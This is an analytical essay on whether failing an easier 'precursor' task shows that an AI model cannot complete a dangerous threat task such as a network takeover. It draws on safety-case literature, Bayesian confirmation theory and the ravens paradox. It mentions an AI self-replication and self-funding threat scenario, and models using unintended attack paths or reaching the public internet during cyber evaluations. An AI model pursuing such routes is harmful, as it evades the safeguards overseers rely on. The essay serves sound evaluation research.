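# Testing whether a precursor capability is necessary when no AI model has yet completed the dangerous task

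## What a prerequisite claim says and where it is used

A prerequisite claim is a claim that an AI model cannot do some harmful thing unless it can also do some easier thing. Such claims are common in cybersecurity and biology, where the harmful thing (such as breaking into a defended network or helping an amateur make a pathogen) is dangerous to test directly and shorter exercises are easier to run. The full dangerous task, or a realistic simulation of it, is the *threat task*. The easier task or ability that someone claims is necessary for it is the *precursor*. The *prerequisite ordering* is the claim that no model can pass the threat task without being able to pass the precursor. If the ordering is true, a developer whose model fails the precursor can conclude that the model cannot do the threat task. But developers usually want to draw this conclusion before any model has completed the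 threat task, and until one does, there is no case that could prove the ordering wrong.

In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a typical prerequisite claim in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash fifty capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The challenges covered skills from different phases of an attack, such as scouting a network, exploiting a flaw and avoiding detection, and the model had thirty commands for each challenge. It solved both warm-up challenges, six of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and none of the twelve hard ones. (The paper's evaluation section gives slightly different counts, four easy and one hard.) The researchers concluded that the model "lacks the skills necessary for real-world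 operations, and is therefore incapable" of carrying out an attack from end to end.

That conclusion may well have been right. The model made simple syntax errors and got stuck trying small variations on a failed idea, so it was unlikely to complete a long intrusion. But the researchers had watched it fail only at parts of an attack. They inferred that it could not carry out a whole one, a step they expressed with the words "necessary" and "therefore".

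### The inability argument

An *inability argument* is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) specifies that the system must lack this capability "even absent any safeguards", which separates the argument from those that rely on monitoring or on the model's good behaviour. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares it to arguing that a robber will not steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

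The argument can form part of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. More often, people leave it unstated. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the argument is implicit whenever someone uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

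Clymer and colleagues do write it out. On their account the developer has to establish all of the following:

- A red team (people who play the attacker) has identified strategies by which users or the AI system could bring about the unacceptable outcome.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them is unable to carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, for example on human demonstrations.
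- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
- The system will go on failing for as long as the deployment lasts, even as it learns or as people modify it.
- The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems it stands in for.

A *proxy task* is any task that evaluators can run safely and whose result they use to infer something about the threat task. The design of proxy tasks relies on the prerequisite claim, because failing a proxy has to imply failing the threat task. The proxy therefore has to be a precursor to the threat task, not just resemble it. The paper describes the tasks as "intended to be such that" this holds, but a red team could be mistaken about whether it does.

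In one of the paper's examples, the strategy is for an AI system to survive and copy itself on the internet while earning money to support itself. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A system that cannot sign up is probably a long way from supporting itself online. But there are other ways to earn money on the internet, so the failure implies much less than the condition requires.

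At the same step, Goemans and colleagues replace a claim about real-world ability with a claim about a suite of test tasks, and add the assumption that the suite and the test conditions represent real-world scenarios. This assumption differs from a prerequisite claim, because a model could do badly on a perfectly representative sample of targets and still get into the one real target that happens to suit it.

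Much of the rest of the list concerns *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and compute that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. In one serious attempt, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with openly released weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before judging its risks. They used web browsing for biology and capture-the-flag practice for cybersecurity. The trained model still fell short of o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. A failure after that training is more informative than a failure at default settings with thirty commands. Clymer and colleagues would discount it somewhat because the training used reinforcement learning, and they think a failure of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is stronger negative evidence.

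Even if perfect elicitation showed that a model cannot do the precursor task, it would not show whether the model needs that ability to complete the dangerous task.

### Easier, correlated, necessary

People who call a task a precursor to a threat task may mean that it is easier than the threat task, that success on one goes together with success on the other, or that the threat task is impossible without the precursor.

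Suppose the precursor is to write a working exploit for a known software flaw, and the threat task is to take over a simulated company network. Imagine a hundred models, tested on both:

- 60 can write the exploit, and 30 of those take over the network.
- 40 cannot write the exploit, and 2 of those take over the network anyway, because they find an administrator's password in a shared folder and log in with it.

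Writing the exploit is the easier task, since 60 models manage it and only 32 manage the takeover. Success on the two tasks is also strongly correlated. Half of the models that can write the exploit manage the takeover, compared with one in twenty of those that cannot. An evaluator who learns that a model has failed to write the exploit should therefore be much less worried about it. But the failure does not rule out a takeover, because two models managed one by using the password instead. The password is an *alternative route*, a way of completing the threat task without the precursor. Failure on the exploit would rule out a takeover only if no such route existed.

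If a precursor is necessary, the other two claims follow. At least as many models can do the precursor as can do the threat task, and no model that lacks the precursor succeeds at the threat task. Evidence that the precursor is easier, or that it correlates with the threat task, is therefore expected when it is necessary, but the same evidence appears among the hundred imaginary models, where it is not necessary.

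The published arguments mix the three claims. UK AISI argues from difficulty that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely" incapable of harder ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes two of the claims within a few lines. The company first treats low scores on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry as an indirect signal that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm, which is a claim of correlation. It then calls the type of information in the questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for that help.

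OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase about cyberattacks. Its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, states that excelling on three cyber evaluations is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to count as High in cyber capability. OpenAI chose the evaluations based on an analysis of past incidents, which found that each incident required three particular skills. A company can set whatever requirements it likes for a rating, but it can be wrong about which skills an attack requires. A skill can also be necessary even if no particular test of it is. OpenAI notes that one of the three evaluations, CVE-Bench, covers only flaws in web applications. A model that was poor at attacking web applications but excellent at attacking operating systems could fail CVE-Bench and still be dangerous.

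Even the correlation can be weaker than expected. GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but it passed eight of eleven scenarios on the company's cyber range, an emulated network for multi-step attacks, where its predecessor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine.

### The empty column

All of this fits in a four-cell table that sorts models by whether they passed the precursor and whether they passed the threat task.

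| | Threat task failed | Threat task passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursor passed** | Compatible with the ordering. Example: Gemini 3 Pro | Compatible with the ordering. No entries yet |
| **Precursor failed** | Compatible with the ordering. Example: Gemini 2.0 Flash | **Would refute the ordering.** No entries yet |

Gemini 3 Pro is in the upper left cell because of its results in November 2025. It solved eleven of the twelve hard challenges in the set that Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed, but none of thirteen new challenges that simulated full attacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for serious cyber risk. These results are good evidence that being able to solve the narrow challenges is not sufficient for a full attack, but they don't show whether it is necessary.

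However, the basis for the threshold decision changed. A few months earlier, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google had justified a similar judgment about Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying that the model could not consistently complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges. Once a successor could complete nearly all of the hard ones, Google relied on a harder set. That is reasonable, and UK AISI advises placing less confidence in an inability argument as results get close to the threshold.

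Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the bottom row of the lower left cell because it failed tests on the pieces of an attack. It is in the left-hand column because Rodriguez and colleagues inferred from those failures that it would also fail at a full attack. That inference assumes the prerequisite claim, so an entry of this kind cannot serve as evidence for the claim.

When a developer argues from a precursor to a threat task that no model has completed, the right-hand column is empty. Testing more models that fail the threat task adds entries only to the left-hand column. Every entry there is compatible with the ordering, so no calculation on that column alone can make up for the missing data. Only an entry in the lower-right cell could refute the ordering, and only if the model actually lacks the precursor ability. A *false failure*, in which the model has the ability but the test missed it (for example,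 because the token budget was too small), would not count.

### One attempt, one model, every model

The meaning of "necessary" also depends on its scope. A step is necessary in a single attempt if that attempt would have failed without it. For example, an attempt in which a model logs in with a stolen password would fail without that password. This doesn't show that other attempts by the same model need the password, let alone attempts by other models.

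Models sometimes solve a test scenario by a path that its designers did not intend. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve OpenAI's range scenario Leaked Token, and according to OpenAI it used an unintended attack path. Gemini 3 Pro took unintended shortcuts in two of the eleven hard challenges it solved. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, and counted both as solved. If they were right, the shortcuts are not counterexamples to the ordering, because it requires only that a successful model be *able* to do the precursor, whether or not the model used it.

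How broad a claim the developer needs depends on the decision. To release one model, the developer needs to claim only that this model cannot do the dangerous task without the precursor, in any attempt and with any tools or further training that users might add during the deployment. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which is evidence that the model is far from the dangerous capability, such as its failure on much easier versions of the task. A standing threshold for all future models requires a much broader claim. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities that a model must have to cause severe harm by the main foreseeable paths. This definition is meant to hold even for models that don't exist yet, whose pattern of strengths may differ from that of present models.

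Test failures go out of date quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. In December, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High cyber capability. By March 2026, it was releasing a general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A developer can rerun the precursor test on each new model, but there is no similar routine way to recheck whether the precursor must come before the dangerous task.

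One could test a prerequisite claim by waiting for a model to complete the threat task and then checking whether it can do the precursor. Clymer and colleagues object that directly testing whether an AI system can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous. Simulations are safer but still carry some risk. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations that outside organisations ran with reduced safeguards.

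The answer would also come late, because an inability argument would be false for the first model to enter the right-hand column, and its developer may already have had to decide what to do with it. In the same month, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out its "Critical" cyber level for a forthcoming model, Astra. One way for a model to reach that level is to devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI could no longer make an inability argument for Astra, whether or not anyone had confirmed which easier abilities such an attack requires.

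## The case that necessity cannot be tested without a success

A sceptic would say that even dozens of models that fail both the precursor and the threat task hardly support the prerequisite ordering. Their failures are compatible with the ordering, but the developer would have seen the same results if the ordering were false and the threat task were too hard for every model so far.

### Twenty failures

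Suppose evaluators test twenty models on a simulated threat task and on a precursor. All twenty fail the threat task. Fourteen also fail the precursor, and six pass it. Suppose too that there are no false failures, so the fourteen really lack the precursor ability.

If the ordering is true, models without the precursor have no chance of passing the threat task, while models with it may have some chance. The natural test is to compare the success rates of the two groups, but both rates are zero. A small group can also have no successes by luck. If each model in a group has a chance p of success, and the models are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate that is compatible with the failures at 95% confidence. It comes to 19.3% for the fourteen models and 39.3% for the six. (A developer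 can also use bounds like these to limit the risk directly, with no claim about order.)

These results fit a success rate of one third among models with the precursor and zero among the others. They also fit a rate of one tenth in both groups, or zero in both. More failures would not show whether the rates differ. With 140 failures instead of 14 and 60 instead of 6, the bounds would fall to 2.1% and 4.9%, which would only show that both rates are close to zero.

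The *Bayes factor* is the number by which the results should multiply the odds that the ordering is true. It equals the probability of the results if the ordering is true, divided by their probability if it is false. Let q be the chance that a model without the precursor passes the threat task if the precursor is not necessary. If the ordering is true, the fourteen models without the precursor were certain to fail. If it is false, the chance that they all fail is (1 − q)^14. The results of the six models with the precursor don't affect the factor, provided that their chance of success is the same whether or not the ordering is true. The Bayes factor is then 1/(1 − q)^14.

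If q is 2%, the factor is about 1.3, and someone who began at 50% confidence in the ordering should move to 57%. If q is 20%, the factor is about 23, and the same person should move to 96%. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on q, and the evaluators have to estimate q from evidence other than the twenty results.

A defender of the ordering who sets q at 20% gets a factor of 23, but only by comparing the ordering with a rival explanation that the failures have nearly ruled out already. If a fifth of the models without the precursor could pass the threat task, models with it should do at least as well, and the chance that all twenty would fail is only about 1%. The more serious rival is that the task is too hard for all present models, in which case q is close to zero and the factor is close to 1.

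Averaging over many values of q to reflect ignorance does not help much either. Treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives a factor of 15, but only by giving weight to values such as 60%, which nobody believes. Treating every value from 0 to 10% as equally likely gives a factor of 1.9.

More testing could not fix a further problem. The developer needs the ordering to hold for the first model that succeeds, and that model may not exist yet. Suppose the alternative route into a company network is searching hundreds of thousands of files for a password, and every present model loses track long before it finds one, so q is zero. A later model might keep track for long enough to take this route while still being unable to write an exploit. The ordering would then be false, but the Bayes factor from present models would be exactly 1, whether evaluators tested fourteen of them or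 fourteen thousand.

### What successes would add

Suppose five models have passed the threat task and all five have the precursor. If the ordering is true, every model that passes must have the precursor. If it is false, and passing is unrelated to having the precursor, then successful models have the precursor only as often as other models do. When 30% of models have it, the chance that all five would is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, and the Bayes factor in favour of the ordering is about 400. Five successes can therefore be much stronger evidence than fourteen failures.

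When 95% of models have the precursor, however, the same five successes give a factor of only 1.3, because almost any five models would have had it. This is the problem of *trivial necessity*. The ability to write a coherent paragraph is probably necessary for guiding an amateur through a laboratory procedure, but nearly every current model has this ability, so successes would provide little evidence that it is necessary.

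Developers cannot ignore trivial necessity, even though an inability argument relies on a precursor that their model fails, because precursors become trivial with time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved nearly all of the hard challenges that had defeated Gemini 2.0 Flash. If nearly all models can do the precursor by the time the first ones pass a threat task, those successes will be weak evidence of whether earlier models needed it.

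The factor of 400 also assumes that a precursor that is not necessary has no connection with success at all. That is rarely plausible, since a generally capable model tends to pass both tests. Among the hundred imaginary models from the previous section, the ability to write an exploit was not necessary, but 30 of the 32 models that took over the network had it. If an evaluator picked five of those 32 at random, all five could probably write the exploit. Using the 60% pass rate among all models, the evaluator would calculate a factor of 13 in favour of necessity. The correct rate to use is 94%, the pass rate among successful models when the ability is not necessary, and it gives a factor of 1.4. With that rate, reaching a factor of 20 would take 47 successes, all by models that can write the exploit.

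If five independent models succeed and all of them have the precursor, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of successful models that lack it is still 45%. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 successful models, all with the precursor.

### Models from one family

All of these figures come from multiplying one probability per model, which is valid only if the models' results are independent given the success rate. Results for models from the same developer are often not independent, because the models may share training data and methods, and a new version is sometimes an old one with further training. If one of them overlooks passwords in shared folders, the others may well overlook them too.

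Suppose the fourteen models without the precursor belong to four families, and members of a family always succeed or fail together. The evaluators then have four independent results, and the Bayes factor is 1/(1 − q)^4.

| Success rate without the precursor, if it is not necessary (q) | Bayes factor, fourteen independent models | Bayes factor, four families |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
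| 5% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 23 | 2.4 |

The upper bound on the success rate of these models rises from 19.3% to 52.7%. Dependence between models also weakens the evidence from successes. If five successful models are all versions of one model, and 30% of families have the precursor, the factor falls from about 400 to 3.3.

Real model families fall somewhere between perfect agreement and independence. Where they fall is difficult to measure on the threat task because every model has failed it. Evaluators could measure how often models in the same family agree on easier tasks, but they would have to assume that those models agree about as often on the threat task. Models from different developers are not fully independent either, because they are trained on much of the same public text with similar methods.

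### Ravens and necessary conditions

Philosophers have argued about evidence of this kind since the 1940s, when Carl Hempel published his paradox of the ravens. Fitelson and Hawthorne explain the paradox in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, a yellow pencil supports the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. But the two claims are logically equivalent, so the pencil must also support the claim that all ravens are black, which most people find absurd.

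The prerequisite ordering amounts to the claim that every model that passes the threat task has the precursor, which has the same form as the claim that all ravens are black. Successful models correspond to ravens, and having the precursor corresponds to being black. The fourteen models that failed both tests correspond to yellow pencils, which are neither ravens nor black. Until a model passes the threat task, evaluators have no raven whose colour they can check.

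The usual Bayesian answer is that the pencil supports the claim, but only very slightly, because non-black things vastly outnumber ravens. This is the calculation from the twenty models, applied to a single object. The factor is 1/(1 − q), where q is now the chance that a non-black object is a raven if some ravens aren't black. For an object picked at random from the universe, q is tiny. It might not be tiny for an AI model that lacks the precursor, so a double failure could be stronger evidence than the pencil.

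Small amounts of support can also add up. *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* (2026) argues that, without severe and unmotivated restrictions on a person's starting beliefs, the combined support from all the non-black non-ravens they expect to see is not negligible compared with the support from all the black ravens. The paper treats this as a failure of the Bayesian answer, but a defender of the ordering could welcome it, since every further double failure would then add some support. However, people see a great many non-black non-ravens, such as pencils, while there are few independent families of AI models. If q is 2%, it takes 149 independent double failures to reach a factor of 20.

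The amount of support also depends on what the evaluators already knew. Fitelson and Hawthorne distinguish learning that an object is neither black nor a raven from learning that an object already known not to be a raven is not black. Intuitively, the colour of a known non-raven has nothing to do with the colour of ravens. Vranas (2003), in *Hempel's Raven Paradox*, makes the same point about drawing objects from a collection of non-ravens, where the hypothesis that all ravens are black is "at no risk of being falsified". Giving the precursor test to models that have already failed the threat task is an experiment of this kind, because no precursor result could refute the ordering. Giving the threat task to models that lack the precursor could refute it, at least if they have some chance of passing.

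Suppose, as in the twenty-model case that gave a factor of 23, that 30% of models have the precursor, that a fifth of those would pass the threat task, and that a fifth of the rest would also pass if the ordering is false. Learning only that all twenty models failed the threat task multiplies the odds on the ordering by about 25, because success is rarer overall if models without the precursor can never pass. Learning afterwards which models passed the precursor multiplies the odds by 0.9. All of the apparent support for the ordering therefore came from the threat-task failures, and the precursor results slightly reduced it.

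Vranas mainly disputes the assumption, in the standard answer to the paradox, that learning an object isn't black should not, on its own, change the probability that all ravens are black. He found almost no one who had defended it, and argues that it is implausible. These calculations make the corresponding assumption about AI models, that learning how many models fail the precursor doesn't change the probability of the ordering. There is some reason to doubt this, because a skill that most models lack is less likely to be an elementary one that every route requires. If so, the fourteen precursor failures count a little against the ordering even before anyone considers the threat task.

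Even a success with the precursor can count against the ordering. Fitelson and Hawthorne repeat an example by the statistician I. J. Good with two possible worlds. The first has 100 black ravens and no other ravens, and the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white raven. Each also has a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so picking a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

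Something similar could happen with a threat task. If the only route is a narrow one through the precursor, perhaps very few models will ever complete the task. If there are many routes, many models will complete it, and most of them will have the precursor anyway because they are generally capable. The first success by a model with the precursor would then be evidence that there are many routes. The factor of 400 leaves this out because it is based only on how many of the five successful models had the precursor, not on how likely those successes were.

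Political scientists have had a similar argument about how to test claims that a condition is necessary for an outcome such as a revolution. In *The Methodology of Necessary Conditions* (2000), Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz set out one of several procedures that test such a claim on a restricted set of cases, chiefly those in which the outcome occurred. An evaluator who used this procedure before any model had completed the dangerous task would have no such cases to study.

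Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argued against testing necessity only on cases where the outcome occurred. He held that if researchers define the population carefully, every case in it contributes to the inference, including those without the outcome. He reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling from all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only from cases with the outcome. Braumoeller and Goertz (2002), in *Watching Your Posterior*, called the technique intriguing and acknowledged it as a fundamental critique of their own procedure. Clarke (2002), in *The Reverend and the Ravens*, traced the dispute to Hempel's paradox and objected that Seawright's account relies on an assumption no Bayesian would make.

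Part of the disagreement is over what to hold constant when comparing the hypothesis with its rival. According to Seawright, earlier writers dismissed some cases as uninformative because they assumed that the overall frequency of either the outcome or the condition was the same under both hypotheses. He thought this assumption was generally inappropriate. For the twenty models, the choice changes the result substantially. The factor of 23 came from fixing the success rate of models that have the precursor. If an analyst instead fixes the overall success rate at 20%, and 30% of models have the precursor, then the ordering implies that two thirds of the models with the precursor should pass the threat task, because all the successes must come from that group. All six of those models failed, which would be very unlikely at that rate. The Bayes factor becomes 0.12, or about eight to one against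 the ordering. With an overall success rate of 2%, it is 0.99, which is almost no evidence either way.

An extra route should let more models succeed, so it seems wrong to insist that the overall success rate must be the same whether or not there are alternative routes. In that respect, Seawright's position is more reasonable for AI evaluations. But the gain he reported came from adding cases without the outcome to cases with it. Evaluators who have only failures are worse off, because their answer, and even its direction, depends on assumptions they can't check using those failures.

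### Pearl's probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a measure that seems to be what a developer wants, the *probability of necessity*. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did occur. For example, a lawyer might ask whether a patient who took a drug and fell ill would have stayed well without it.

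Applied to AI models, the probability of necessity is the probability that a model which has the precursor and passed the threat task would have failed without the precursor. Such a model has to exist before anyone can ask whether it would have failed. Let a be the success rate of models with the precursor and b the success rate of models without it. If the precursor were distributed among models as if at random, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity would be (a − b)/a, or zero if that is negative. When no model has succeeded, the observed values of a and b are both zero, so the bound is zero divided by zero. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) excludes this case by assuming that the outcome has a positive probability among those exposed to the cause, because otherwise the probability of necessity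 is not well defined.

The absence of successes so far doesn't prove that success is impossible. If a model with the precursor could succeed, the probability of necessity has a true value, but evaluators have no successful models from which to estimate it.

A high probability of necessity would not establish the ordering either. Among the hundred imaginary models, the success rates were 50% with the ability to write the exploit and 5% without it. If the ability was distributed at random, the probability of necessity is at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten of the successful models that could write the exploit would have failed without that ability. Yet the two models that used the password still refute the ordering. The measure describes how often successful models depended on an ability they had, while a developer making an inability argument is worried about a model that never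 had it.

### What other evidence must supply

People often know that something is necessary without counting passes and failures. The argument so far has been about such counts, so it doesn't settle whether developers should drop claims of necessity and measure the target directly, as the evaluation organisation Apollo Research advises. For example, nobody has run 1,500 metres in under three minutes. Anyone who does will have to run at least one of the fifteen 100-metre stretches in under twelve seconds, so a runner who can't cover 100 metres in under twelve seconds can't do it. We can establish this by arithmetic, without waiting for someone to succeed.

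Most precursor claims about AI models are like a coach's claim that the first person to run a mile in under three minutes will need to have trained at altitude. The coach may have good reasons, drawn from physiology and other runners' careers, and it would be silly to ignore them just because nobody has run that fast yet. But they are reasons to expect that someone who trained at altitude will do it first, and someone who didn't still might.

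So the sceptic is right that present models' failures on a threat task cannot establish the ordering by themselves, and wrong if the conclusion is that nothing else could bear on it. To be useful, the other evidence has to supply what the failures leave out:

- **Reasons why alternative routes would not work.** A description of how an attack could use the precursor does not show that every attack must. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting from a set of abilities and asking, as a red team would, what harm they could enable. Applied here, someone would list what a model can do without the precursor and try hard to complete the threat task with only that.
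- **An estimate of q from outside the threat task.** Double failures support the ordering only to the extent that models without the precursor would otherwise have been expected to succeed. That expectation might come from people who lack the skill, or from comparable tasks that some models have passed.
- **A comparison at equal general ability.** If everyone who completed a task had the precursor, it matters how many equally capable people or models had it as well. Without that figure, evidence of necessity looks the same as trivial necessity or an ordinary correlation.
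- **Independent cases that could have refuted the claim.** Ten versions of one model do not amount to ten tests. Nor does it help to give a precursor test to models that have already failed the threat task.
- **A reason to expect the order to carry over.** An order found among human experts, or on easier tasks, has to hold for the first AI model that passes the threat task.
- **Evidence that the failed test shows a missing ability.** The fourteen invented models lacked the precursor by assumption, but a real model's failure may be a false one.

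## Taking the order from task analysis and from people who have done the task

A developer can accept the sceptic's whole argument about failures and still claim to know, from studying the task, that a precursor is necessary. Anyone who takes over a company's network has to get into it, and professional penetration testers know what that usually takes from how networks operate and from attacks that worked. OpenAI relied on this kind of knowledge when it took its three cyber skills from an analysis of past incidents. Whether that analysis is correct does not depend on how any model performs in tests.

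A good task analysis would supply something that twenty failures can't, which is a reason to think that other routes would not work.

### From a risk model to a pass mark

Goemans and colleagues show how this reasoning could apply to a cyberattack. They start with a *risk model*, which combines a threat actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In their running example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits software vulnerabilities to attack critical national infrastructure. An AI system would be dangerous under this risk model if it made the non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, their name for the next tier up. They propose that developers test at least the easiest risk models, based on the same reasoning about difficulty that UK AISI uses.

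Goemans and colleagues next turn the risk model into proxy tasks, using two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Evaluators set a pass mark for each suite by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. If non-experts who use the AI system still score below the apprentices' mark, the developer concludes that the system would not raise them to apprentice level in a real attack either.

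That conclusion is about necessity, but the paper defines a proxy task as one on which performance is "correlated with performance on the high-level capability". Goemans and colleagues then call the proxies adequate if failure to reach the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. Correlation doesn't support that implication, as the example of the imaginary models that logged in with a password showed. The word "either" is also ambiguous. If failing one suite is enough, then finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them must both be necessary, and an attacker who exploits a flaw that somebody else found is a counterexample. If the system has to fail both suites, the claim is easier to defend, but fewer systems will qualify.

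Goemans and colleagues accept several kinds of support for the choice of proxies. One is that the challenges resemble the necessary steps of the attack, or predict success at them. Experts can estimate how well each type of attacker would do on the suites. Evaluators can also run *prediction evals*, which test whether someone can forecast how results will carry over to untested conditions. Outsiders can check the selection, since a developer under commercial pressure might pick tasks that its system does badly on. Goemans and colleagues think the pass mark should ideally come from a baseline experiment in which real non-experts and apprentices attempt the suites.

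A baseline experiment doesn't give the developer enough evidence for the argument. Suppose apprentices solve 60% of the challenges and non-experts solve 20%. Evaluators then know how each group typically scores, but they don't know whether a person who scores 20% would fail at a real intrusion, because nobody in the experiment attempts one. The claim that the challenges resemble "necessary steps" therefore still depends on an expert's account of how attacks work.

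The template also treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest attaching probabilities, which could make a large difference. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the list of risk models is complete, and has the same confidence in the proxy tasks, the pass marks and the elicitation. If the four are independent, the probability that all of them hold is about 66%.

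### What an arrow in a capability graph means

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, describe a more general structure that they think underlies most tests of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators draw a *capability graph*, in which each node is a capability and arrows, which never form a loop, show how the capabilities are related. They then write and run tasks that measure the capabilities, turn each result into a probability that the model can solve the task, and combine these into a probability that the model has the harmful capability. In practice, evaluators usually do much of this implicitly, without drawing a graph or writing down any probabilities.

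According to Balesni and colleagues, the arrows stand for "dependencies or influences". Someone making an inability argument needs to know which of the two each arrow represents. Suppose a graph has arrows from "write an exploit" and "find a password" to "get into the network", and that a model which gets in has a 50% chance of completing the takeover. The model can never write the exploit, but it has a 10% chance of finding a password. Its chance of a takeover is zero if getting in requires both abilities, and 5% if either is enough. The two graphs look identical unless the evaluators mark which arrows are alternatives, as engineers do in the fault trees they use to analyse accidents.

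When a graph allows alternative routes, a single arrow cannot show that a precursor is necessary. The precursor is necessary only if every route to the harmful capability passes through it, so a claim of necessity depends mostly on whether the evaluator has left out any routes. For example, an evaluator who omits "find a password" will draw a graph in which exploit writing looks indispensable, and no one could detect the mistake from the graph alone.

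Balesni and colleagues list the assumption that the graph captures every relevant capability. They suggest consulting a diverse set of experts and updating the graph regularly, but concede that there is "no agreed upon procedure" for ensuring completeness. They separately assume that the tests cover every node, or that poor results on the existing tests strongly predict poor results on the missing ones. A developer could satisfy this second assumption even if the graph were missing a route.

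Even an incomplete graph is useful because it commits the evaluators to a specific account of the threat task, which other people can challenge by proposing a missing route. It also gives the evaluators intermediate points at which to score partial progress. But a graph that experts draw from memory records the routes they know, and they may know those routes because people have always used them.

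### Logical and practical necessity

A model cannot report what is in a file unless it has received the information in the file. This is a logical necessity, so it will hold for any future model. (A model could guess, but the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge is usually a random string.) The model does not have to open the file, though. It could find a copy in a backup or persuade an employee to read it out. A precursor test of whether the model can open the file is therefore narrower than the logical requirement.

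A skill is a *practical necessity* if everyone who has done the task so far has needed it. Taxi drivers once had to memorise a city's streets to find the quickest way across it. Interviews with every good driver in the city would have correctly found no exceptions, but only among drivers without satellite navigation. Once it arrived, people who had memorised nothing could do the same job.

Requirements that hold by logic, such as being able to read a file, tend to be ones that current models already meet, so developers can't use them to support an inability argument. But the skills that models still lack, such as writing a difficult exploit, tend to be necessary only in the practical sense. There are exceptions, such as a limit on the number of commands. If an attack takes at least 500 commands, a system that can never issue more than thirty will not complete it. The testers limited Gemini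 2.0 Flash to thirty commands per challenge, but an attacker could raise that limit.

OpenAI's analysis of past incidents gives evidence of practical necessity, but it covers only the right-hand column of the four-cell table because incident reports describe attacks that happened. They leave out the many people who had all three skills and never managed an attack. Without a count of those people, an analyst can't rule out trivial necessity.

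### What people who have finished the task add

Unlike any model so far, experts can complete the threat task, or at least a realistic simulation of it. They can therefore provide the successful cases that are missing from the model data.

Suppose 40 security professionals attempt a simulated network takeover and also take the precursor test. Eight complete the takeover, and all eight pass the precursor. So do 22 of the 32 who fail the takeover, which makes 30 passes among the 40. If people need the precursor, the eight were certain to have it. If the precursor has nothing to do with success, each of them had a 75% chance of having it, and the chance that all eight would is 0.75^8, or about 10%. The Bayes factor in favour of necessity is about 10. It takes someone from 50% confidence to 91%. (The factor is 13 if the analyst treats the eight as a draw from exactly these 40 people.)

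| | Takeover failed | Takeover completed |
|---|---|---|
| **Precursor passed** | 22 | 8 |
| **Precursor failed** | 10 | 0 |

Each of the eight could have refuted the claim, and none did. Evaluators can also recruit more professionals, but they can't create more independent families of models.

However, the factor of 10 ignores general ability, as does the factor of 400 for the five successful models, and good professionals tend to be good at both tasks. Suppose the 15 people who did best on other exercises include all eight who completed the takeover, and 14 of the 15 pass the precursor. If the evaluators look only at this group, the factor falls to 1.7.

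The bottom row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. All ten professionals who lacked the precursor failed the takeover, but at 95% confidence their true success rate could be as high as 25.9%. The success rate of those who had the precursor was 26.7%, so the results are just about compatible with the precursor making no difference. Testing 160 professionals in the same proportions would be much more useful, because the upper bound would fall to 7.2%.

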